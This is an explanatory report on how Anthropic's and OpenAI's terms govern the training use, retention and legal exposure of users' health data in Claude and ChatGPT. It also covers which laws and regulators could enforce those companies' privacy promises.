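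Anthropic describes the same arrangement as a choice to allow training. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic told Free, Pro and Max users that they would see the choice in a pop-up window, while new users would make it when signing up. After 8 October 2025, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for the Open Terms Archive, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Her label fits the legal text better, since a user who does nothing to refuse has given Anthropic permission, although Anthropic did ask its users and give them a chance to refuse.

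Wheeler writes that the new policy took effect on 25 September. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists 28 September, which the company later changed to 8 October.

People who already had an account in autumn 2025 made this choice at least three months before Claude could connect to medical records. They may not have been thinking about health data at the time, but the same setting now applies to any lab report they paste into a chat. They can change it in their privacy settings at any time.

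The change also affected how long Anthropic keeps chats. If a user allows training, the company keeps new and resumed chats for five years, so reopening an old conversation about a diagnosis brings it under the new rule. If she refuses, the earlier 30-day period still applies, counted from when she deletes a chat. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic also promises not to use deleted chats for future training.

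### Fetched results and pasted results

According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's consumer help page *Is my data used for model training?*, the material the company may train on includes the entire conversation but not "raw content from connectors". Connector data may be included "if it's directly copied into your conversation with Claude".

Anthropic lists HealthEx in its directory of connectors, so the exclusion should apply to an A1C result that Claude fetches from HealthEx. It doesn't apply if the woman copies the same number from her hospital's website and pastes it into the chat. It is less clear whether Apple Health counts as a connector. The help page's examples are Google Drive and MCP servers, but Claude reads Apple Health through the phone's operating system. Apple Health users therefore have to rely more on the January sentence.

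The help page's exclusion matters more under Anthropic's privacy policy of 8 July 2026. When Claude retrieves data from a connected service, that data now "becomes part of your Inputs", according to ConductAtlas's comparison of the January and July versions. Another clause allows Anthropic to train on Inputs unless the user opts out. On their own, these two clauses would let Anthropic train on the fetched A1C result. Anthropic's more specific statements in the announcement and on the help page rule that out.

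Neither statement makes clear whether Anthropic may train on Claude's answers. Suppose Claude fetches three years of results and writes that the woman's A1C has risen from 6.4% to 7.2%. That sentence contains her health data, but it is now part of the conversation rather than "raw content" from a connector, so the consumer terms let Anthropic train on it if she allows training. The January promise would forbid this if "users' health data" includes the figures in Claude's replies. That seems the natural reading, because a promise that covered the lab report but not Claude's summary of it would offer little protection, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it in these documents.

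### The health data policy for Washington and similar states

Anthropic's Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy applies when people use Claude for personal purposes. Anthropic addresses it to residents of Washington and other states with "consumer health data" laws, such as Nevada. A Pro subscriber in a state without such a law can't be sure that the policy applies to her.

The policy covers health data that people in those states provide directly, "including if you elect to connect" an app. Anthropic's change log describes a smaller group, only those who connect health apps to Claude, but in the policy connecting an app is just one example. A Seattle resident who types that she takes metformin has provided consumer health data even if she never connects an app. The definition also includes genetic data, location data that could reveal a visit to a clinic, and anything from which Anthropic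 could infer a health condition.

The health policy lists three uses of data, which are running the app connection, meeting security and legal duties, and, with aggregated data, working to "develop, test and improve" services. It doesn't list training on an individual's chats. It also prevails over the general privacy policy where the two conflict. The general policy allows training on the Seattle resident's typed health details if her training setting is on, but she could argue that the health policy overrides that permission.

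A serious weakness in the argument is that the list also omits answering a typed question, unless the user has connected an app. If the list were complete, Anthropic couldn't lawfully let Claude respond to her message about metformin. The list probably supplements the general policy, which Anthropic refers readers to for more information about how it uses data. Anthropic also reserves the right to ask for consent to particular uses, and it could claim that a user who left training on had consented. A regulator might not accept such a general setting as consent to a use of health data.

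The policy contains no retention period and no statement on whether Anthropic trains on health data. It also leaves unclear what Anthropic may do with "aggregated" data. Anthropic's general policy lists training its AI models as one possible use of aggregated or de-identified data. If the same applies to health data, the company could train on statistics or de-identified text from many patients' chats without breaking this policy. Whether that would break the January promise depends on whether de-identified data still counts as "users' health data".

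### Five cases

The table shows how these documents apply to the same lab result in different places. "Flagged" means that Anthropic's automated safety systems picked out the content.

| Case | May Anthropic train on it? | How long does Anthropic keep it? | Clause relied on | What the documents don't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHI in a covered feature of a HIPAA-ready Enterprise chat | No | For the period the customer sets; up to two years if flagged | Commercial Terms, section B; the BAA's limits on using PHI | Whether a thumbs-up changes the answer |
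| A result that Claude fetches through HealthEx for a Pro user | No | No separate period for fetched records | January sentence; help page on raw connector content | Whether Anthropic may train on Claude's answer about the result; whether the five-year rule applies to the fetched data |
| The same result pasted into a Pro chat, training on | Yes, under the general terms | Five years, unless she deletes the chat | Consumer terms; help page on copied content | Whether the January sentence or the state health data policy forbids it |
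| The same result pasted into a Pro chat, training off | No, unless flagged or the subject of feedback | Up to 30 days after she deletes the chat; up to two years if flagged | Opt-out clause in the consumer terms | Whether the January sentence overrides the safety exception |
| A Pro chat that the user rates with a thumbs-up | Yes, even with training off | Up to five years | Feedback exception in the consumer terms | Whether deleting the chat also deletes the feedback copy; whether the January sentence protects health details in it |

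People are most likely to be surprised by how pasted results are treated. A patient who doesn't trust HealthEx with her full record may copy one number into Claude by hand, which keeps the rest of her record away from both HealthEx and Anthropic. But if training is on, that number has less protection than it would have had through the connector. She can avoid this by turning training off before she pastes it.

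The nurse who put a discharge summary into her own Pro account is in the same position, except that the data belong to a patient. If her training setting is on, Anthropic's general terms allow the company to train on the summary and keep it for five years. The patient can't change the setting and probably doesn't know the chat exists.

Users can also ask health questions in incognito chats, which Anthropic doesn't use to improve Claude even when the user has allowed training. This suits a single question about a test result, although the help page doesn't cover what happens if the user rates an incognito chat or Anthropic's systems flag it.

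A patient who clicks thumbs-up after a helpful explanation gives Anthropic the whole conversation, including anything she said earlier about her drinking or depression, so ratings need care even though the button looks trivial. As with commercial customers, Anthropic unlinks the chat from her account ID and excludes raw connector content, but anything she typed or pasted is still included.

### What Anthropic can do without training

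Anthropic can still store health data that it promises not to train on, and stored data can reach other people. Since July, the privacy policy has allowed Anthropic to share personal data with authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as complying with the law, preventing serious harm or protecting Anthropic's own rights. A patient whose medical history comes up in a custody dispute has more reason to worry about a demand for her chats than about model training.

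Anthropic may also use conversations for safety review, and turning training off doesn't prevent the review or the data retention that follows. Suppose the woman asks how much insulin would be dangerous, because she thinks she has injected twice. An automated system might flag the question as a sign of self-harm. Anthropic may then examine the conversation and keep it for up to two years. According to DeleteMe, a company that sells data-removal services, Anthropic can keep the associated safety scores for up to seven years.

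Anthropic can also train on flagged chats, though for a limited purpose. It unlinks them from the user's ID and uses them to train internal "classification and generative models" for trust and safety, which help it detect misuse. It can link a chat to the user again to enforce its rules. The July policy describes the grounds for this more broadly, adding "harmful content" to possible violations of the Usage Policy.

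If the woman's insulin question included results from HealthEx, the documents would be hard to reconcile. The January sentence has no exception for safety models, but under the consumer terms Anthropic will train on flagged material even after a user opts out. Anthropic might remove connector data first, but it hasn't said whether it does.

Anthropic can also analyse how people use Claude. It might count how many users ask about diabetes, or test whether people with connected records return more often. The July policy added research on the social effects of AI as a purpose for using data, and it allows Anthropic to publish aggregated, de-identified or anonymised findings. It also lists answers from Anthropic's own studies and interviews among the material for model training, so a volunteer who discusses her illness in an interview can't rely on her chat setting to keep it out of training.

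Memory is also separate from training. When Claude remembers that a user has diabetes, it looks up a note saved in her account, and the model itself doesn't change. HLTH, SiliconANGLE and Neowin reported at the launch that health data stayed out of memory. Anthropic didn't promise this in its launch announcement, and the exclusion is now a default that users can change.

Changing the setting for memory of sensitive topics could indirectly affect training. If Claude recalls a user's diabetes from memory while helping her plan meals, the detail becomes part of an ordinary conversation. The consumer help page lists no exception for remembered details, so someone who leaves both this setting and training on should assume that Anthropic may train on that conversation.

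### How much the pledge is worth

In *The health AI agent rush* (2026), Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compares five health products that technology companies launched between January and March 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity all promised not to train on health data, but Christakis argues that such a commitment "is narrower than it appears". It needn't rule out using the data for product analytics, quality improvement or statistical research. Amazon also reserves the right to train on "abstracted patterns" that don't directly identify anyone. Christakis concludes that there is a large and mostly undisclosed gap between not training foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and not learning from the data at all.

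Anthropic's documents mostly support Christakis's argument. They allow aggregated use, research and safety work, and they are vague about the retention of connected health data. Christakis finds the same vagueness in every product except, in part, Perplexity's. His argument fits Anthropic less well when he says all five companies promise not to train "foundation models" on health data, because Anthropic's January sentence refers simply to "models". On its face, this broader wording also rules out training a small internal classifier on health data, which makes the exceptions in Anthropic's other terms harder to reconcile with the promise.

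OpenAI has narrowed its promise not to train on health data. An earlier help page, *What is Health in ChatGPT?*, said that OpenAI didn't train its foundation models on health information, "including conversations, memory, and files". The promise in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, covers only data synced from connected accounts. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to that data to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. If a ChatGPT user asks about her A1C, for example, OpenAI may train on the discussion unless she turns model improvement off. Anthropic's January sentence arguably gives users more protection, but Anthropic hasn't said as directly whether it trains on such conversations.

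Christakis also points out that these products do nothing for the far larger number of people who discuss their health with a chatbot without connecting any records. He proposes a "sealed mode" for all sensitive conversations that would ban training and advertising, strictly limit retention, keep memory separate, allow little human review, and use encryption strong enough to restrict the provider's own access. None of the five products meets that standard. Claude's incognito chats meet a small part of it, since Anthropic doesn't use them to improve the model and anyone can start one without connecting medical records.

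Even so, Christakis calls the no-training commitments "meaningful steps". They matter in practice because a company can delete a stored chat much more easily than it can remove one patient's details from a model trained on them. Anthropic says that deleting a conversation prevents future training, and it warns in its privacy policy that requests concerning its training dataset are "complex" to carry out. If Anthropic never trains on the woman's A1C results, she can delete the chat later and expect the company to delete its copy within 30 days, unless its systems have flagged the chat or she has rated it.

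## Who can enforce or check Anthropic's promises to consumers?

If Anthropic broke its promise by training a model on the A1C results that the woman with diabetes fetched through HealthEx, HHS couldn't act for her, because HIPAA doesn't apply to her Claude account. In January 2026, Hart interviewed three health law specialists about this gap for The Verge article *Giving your healthcare info to a chatbot is, unsurprisingly, a terrible idea*.

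Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said that protection for such data "largely depends on what companies promise in their privacy policies and terms of use". The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and most states don't have one either. Hannah van Kolfschooten, who researches digital health law at the University of Basel, said that the company may change those terms later, so users have to trust it not to. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told Hart that "the value of HIPAA is that if you mess up, there's enforcement", and that a company that follows it voluntarily faces few consequences if it breaks the rules.

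They were speaking mainly about ChatGPT Health. Hart mentions Claude only briefly, and he repeats the launch wording about consumers that Anthropic later corrected. But the legal argument applies to Claude too, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a covered entity or a business associate when it serves an individual, and the two cases differ only in the details of each company's promises.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is unlikely to enforce or check Anthropic's promises. Gerke explained that whether software counts as a medical device depends heavily on its maker's stated purpose, so companies that disclaim medical use largely escape oversight. Van Kolfschooten thinks one could reasonably argue that a tool that interprets lab results is a device whatever its maker says. Even if the FDA treated such a tool as a device, it would mainly examine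 whether the tool was safe and effective, not whether the company trained on users' records.

### Laws that apply outside HIPAA

The law firm Epstein Becker Green names several laws that may apply to Claude's health features for individuals, including the FTC Act, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Washington's My Health My Data Act is the strongest state law aimed specifically at health data outside HIPAA. Van Kolfschooten also told Hart that users "are not protected by law", which goes too far.

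| Law | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Consumers anywhere in the US | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, or an unfair practice that causes them substantial harm | The FTC |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | People with a personal health record outside HIPAA | Someone obtains unsecured health data without the person's authorisation, or the company discloses it | The FTC |
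| My Health My Data Act | Washington residents, and people whose health data a company collects in the state | Using or sharing health data without the required consent, selling it without signed authorisation, or refusing a valid deletion request | The state attorney general; individuals who lose money or property |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | California residents | Refusing a valid request to see, correct or delete data; ignoring an opt-out from its sale; poor security that leads to a breach | The attorney general and the state's privacy agency; individuals only after certain breaches |

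The FTC Act matters most for the training promise. It covers advertising and announcements as well as contracts, so the FTC could act on the January sentence even though Anthropic put it in a launch post. Sara Geoghegan of EPIC, criticizing ChatGPT, told The Record that it "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises", but the FTC can enforce those.

The FTC also judges a claim by how reasonable consumers would understand it. A company can be liable if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false. This could help the woman with diabetes, because the FTC could hold Anthropic to the natural meaning of "health data", which includes Claude's summary of her results.

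EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), an extract from a Startup Fortune article, claims that no federal constraint like HIPAA's stops OpenAI from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. No federal statute bans such sales outright. But OpenAI has less freedom to make them than a company that had promised nothing, because it states in its health notice that it doesn't sell users' personal data, and selling the data while saying so would be deceptive.

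The Health Breach Notification Rule covers electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and that a company manages mainly for the individual. HealthEx's combined record seems to fit. Claude is harder to classify because most of its uses have nothing to do with health. But the rule also covers certain businesses that deal with such records. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the FTC's 2024 amendments extended this group to businesses that offer products through any online service, including mobile apps, but limited it to those that access health records or send unsecured data to them. Claude reads the woman's record at HealthEx, so the rule may cover Anthropic.

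A company covered by the rule must notify affected people within 60 days, as hospitals must under HIPAA. If someone accesses the data without permission, the FTC presumes they also acquired it, unless the company has reliable evidence that they didn't.

Washington gives its residents more protection. The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) covers the collection, sharing, security and sale of health data, as well as consumers' rights, and it brings violations under the state's consumer protection act. Before a company uses health data for a purpose missing from its health data policy, it must disclose the purpose and get the person's affirmative consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Anthropic's policy for Washington doesn't list training on an individual's chats, so a Washington subscriber would have a good argument that the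 company needs her specific consent before it trains on health details she types.

She would have a harder time suing over it herself. Washington's consumer protection act requires her to show an injury to "business or property", and embarrassment or anxiety about a leaked diagnosis wouldn't normally qualify. The attorney general doesn't have to show such an injury. In California, an individual can sue under the privacy act only when poor security has led to a breach of certain unencrypted data, including medical information. Elsewhere, a subscriber may have to rely on the FTC or her state's general law against deceptive business practices.

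### GoodRx and BetterHelp

The FTC has used these powers against health companies outside HIPAA. In 2023 GoodRx, a prescription drug discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million for sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*.

The fine depended on the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the FTC was enforcing for the first time. The FTC treated GoodRx's own sharing as a breach that the company should have reported to users. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation if it broke only the ban on deception, so it matters whether the rule covers Anthropic. The settlement also barred GoodRx from sharing health data for advertising and required it to get users' consent for other sharing and ask recipients to delete the data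 they had received.

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed the same year to pay $7.8 million towards customer refunds. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep users' health information private and then given email addresses, IP addresses and answers from its intake questionnaire to companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. The FTC's order banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and required a privacy programme with outside assessments. Neither BetterHelp nor GoodRx admitted wrongdoing.

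BetterHelp also displayed a HIPAA seal on its website. The FTC alleged that the seal misled visitors because no government agency or other outside body had reviewed its practices and found that they met HIPAA's requirements. This allegation is the closest precedent for complaints about Anthropic's "HIPAA-ready" label.

The FTC would have a much weaker case against Anthropic than against BetterHelp, which displayed its seal while sharing data with advertisers. Anthropic's label accurately describes something organisations can buy, and the company removed the mention of consumers from the sentence after 27 days. But its product page still puts "HIPAA-ready infrastructure" alongside connections meant for individual subscribers, and the FTC would look at the impression the whole page leaves.

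The FTC has also ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with data it had improperly collected from children. Losing a large model would cost Anthropic far more than GoodRx's fine. The FTC might hesitate to order a model deleted over a small amount of health data in an enormous training set, but the possibility gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its promise.

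### When the company changes its promise

Shachar told Hart that companies "could always go back and change their privacy practices". But the FTC warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly loosening their privacy terms and applying the new terms to data they already hold could be unfair or deceptive.

The FTC had already brought such a case against 1Health, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene. In 2020 the company allowed more types of businesses to receive customers' data, without notifying existing customers or getting their consent. 1Health settled in 2023 for $75,000 and had to strengthen its protection of genetic data.

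This lets companies offer worse terms for new data, as long as they are open about it. Anthropic's 2025 reversal on training mostly fits within that limit, since the company announced the change and applied it to old chats only if users resumed them.

OpenAI provides the best evidence for the experts' warning, since its promise about health conversations changed within a year:

- On 7 January, in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company said that it didn't train its foundation models on conversations in Health. That was then a separate space in ChatGPT, and health information was never to flow back into other chats.
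- On 23 July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) extended connected records to ordinary chats, with the user's permission. The company promised not to train on conversations that used those records, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose".
- By 19 November, OpenAI had replaced that promise with the narrower one in its current health notice.

OpenAI had a practical reason for the July change, since more than 70% of health conversations among people with access were taking place outside the dedicated space. But that doesn't explain why it turned its firm promise about training into a setting in November. OpenAI says it wants to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". Someone who connected her records in August because of the July promise would need to see the new notice and check her settings. OpenAI says only that it "may" send additional notice of material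 changes. If it applied the new rule to her August conversations without asking her, the FTC's position on old data would be relevant.

The promise Anthropic made in January was still in its announcement in November, but nothing there commits Anthropic to keeping it for any length of time. OpenAI's July promise lasted less than four months.

Christakis asks whether companies will keep the privacy commitments they made while building trust once they want more revenue from these products. He notes that OpenAI also earns money from advertising, while Anthropic limits its health features to paying subscribers. Anthropic therefore has less reason to exploit the data for advertisers, but it still has reason to want better training data.

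Christakis also warns that switching becomes prohibitively difficult once people have connected years of records to one service. That is probably too pessimistic for HealthEx users, because HealthEx holds their combined record outside Claude and also supplies records to Microsoft Copilot Health. They could connect the same record to a competitor, although their old conversations wouldn't move with it.

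### Court orders, breaches and a sale

Even if Anthropic keeps every promise, a court can order it to hand over a user's chats. HIPAA restricts how a hospital responds to legal demands for records. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a judge's order, the hospital generally needs assurance that someone has tried to notify the patient or sought a court order protecting the records. Anthropic has no such duty under HIPAA for a consumer's chats. The Startup Fortune extract describes this as "far fewer procedural hurdles", which is fair for HIPAA, but other laws and court rules may still limit a demand.

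OpenAI's copyright dispute with The New York Times and other publishers shows how broad such orders can be. In May 2025 a court required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. That requirement ended for new conversations in September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

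The users weren't parties to the case and had no reason to expect it to affect them. Removing names also protects privacy less in a long conversation about an unusual illness than in a request for a recipe. A similar order against Anthropic would override the company's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days.

No promise can remove the risk of a breach. Christakis points out that five companies are gathering medical records and years of data from wearable devices at the same time, so one breach could affect people in many places at once. Hackers could also break into intermediaries such as HealthEx. The woman with diabetes would probably be entitled to notice under the FTC's rule or a state breach law, though not under HIPAA, if hackers stole her record from HealthEx.

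Finally, a company may be sold. Geoghegan gave CyberScoop the example of 23andMe, the genetic testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. The head of the FTC warned that any buyer should honour the company's privacy promises, and more than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent.

In June 2025 the bankruptcy court approved, over the objections of several states, the sale of 23andMe for $305 million to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data. This was better than many had feared, but it followed intense public attention and a bid from a founder. The DNA data of customers who did nothing still passed to a different organisation.

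Anthropic isn't in a comparable position, but its users would face the same problem if it sold its consumer business. The FTC could hold a buyer to promises about data already collected, but the buyer could set new terms for later conversations. The surest protection for users would be to delete old chats and disconnect HealthEx before the sale.

### Who can check from outside

The FTC can punish a broken promise only after somebody discovers it. Consumer Reports exposed GoodRx's data sharing in 2020 by examining what GoodRx's website and app sent to other companies. Outsiders can't watch Anthropic's training this way, and Claude's answers would rarely reveal whether one person's lab results were used in it. The evidence would have to come from an employee, a leak, or documents that the FTC or a court forced Anthropic to produce.

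Christakis compared the five health products on 16 dimensions and found no independent verification of any of them. All five companies said they encrypt health data in storage and in transit. None had published a detailed description of its security, and none used encryption that would stop the company itself from reading health conversations. Such encryption would also limit what a company could hand over to a court. Four of the five companies described their limits on staff access vaguely or not at all.

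Christakis also reports that all five store health conversations separately from ordinary chats, which doesn't match Anthropic's help page. OpenAI gave up its fully separate space in July, after he made his comparison. His retention finding also needs updating, because OpenAI now says it deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. Anthropic hasn't made an equally clear commitment for data from HealthEx.

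Outside auditors do check Anthropic, so it is too broad to say that there is "no independent verification" of the company. For its two ISO certificates, auditors assess how it manages security and AI, and its SOC 2 audits test controls such as system access and incident response.

These audits make careless handling of data less likely, but they aren't designed to confirm that Anthropic kept connected health records out of training. A SOC 2 audit must cover security, but privacy is optional. If privacy is included, the auditor tests the company's controls against its stated commitments. Companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so a Pro subscriber can't easily find out whether anyone has tested the promise not to train on her health records.

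A more useful audit would trace data from the four health connections through Anthropic's systems and report publicly on whether any of it entered a training set. Anthropic could commission one without a new law. The public report would also give the FTC a specific claim to enforce if the company's practice later changed.

Voluntary codes can help in a similar way. CyberScoop reports that b.well, which connects medical records to ChatGPT, is accountable to the FTC because it follows a code of conduct from the CARIN Alliance, an industry group. A company that publicly claims to follow such a code can face action for deception if it doesn't.

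### The bill in the Senate

Congress is considering a bill that would give the government more direct powers over consumer health data. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), the committee approved a heavily rewritten version 22 to 0 on 30 July 2026.

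The bill would protect identifiable health data even if no hospital or insurer ever held it. People could see and correct their data, move it to another service, and have it deleted within 30 days. Companies would need written authorisation to sell health data or use it for marketing, and they could keep it only as long as reasonably necessary, with some exceptions.

The bill's AI provisions may matter most to Claude users. HHS would have to issue binding rules on how much health data companies may use to train, test and operate AI models, and review those rules at least every three years. The bill would also tighten de-identification by requiring at least an expert's assessment of the re-identification risk, rather than allowing companies to rely only on removing HIPAA's 18 listed identifiers. This would limit Anthropic's freedom to treat health conversations as de-identified and use them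 for research or training.

The bill would bar companies from transferring health data to a government body without a warrant, subpoena or other compulsory process, a stricter standard than the good-faith test in Anthropic's current policy. But it would not block a valid court order, and the woman with diabetes still couldn't sue over a violation. The FTC and HHS would enforce the law, and stronger state laws such as Washington's would remain in force.

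These protections would also take time, because HHS would have 18 months to write the regulations. If the bill became law in December 2026, they wouldn't be due until June 2028. The Petrie-Flom Center's article also predicts legal challenges. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down an HHS rule that gave extra protection to reproductive health records, about a year after HHS issued it. The new bill would give HHS clearer authority than it had for that rule, but the article predicts that agencies expecting lawsuits will write cautious rules, perhaps giving a fertility log no more protection than a step count.

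Another proposal would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, as *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in June. A House committee has held a hearing on a Republican-led draft of a general federal privacy standard. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that supporters called the draft a sensible extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said it was weak and favoured companies over consumers.

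Cassidy's bill has made the clearest progress, but the latest action listed on IFEBP's tracking page, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 4 August. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.
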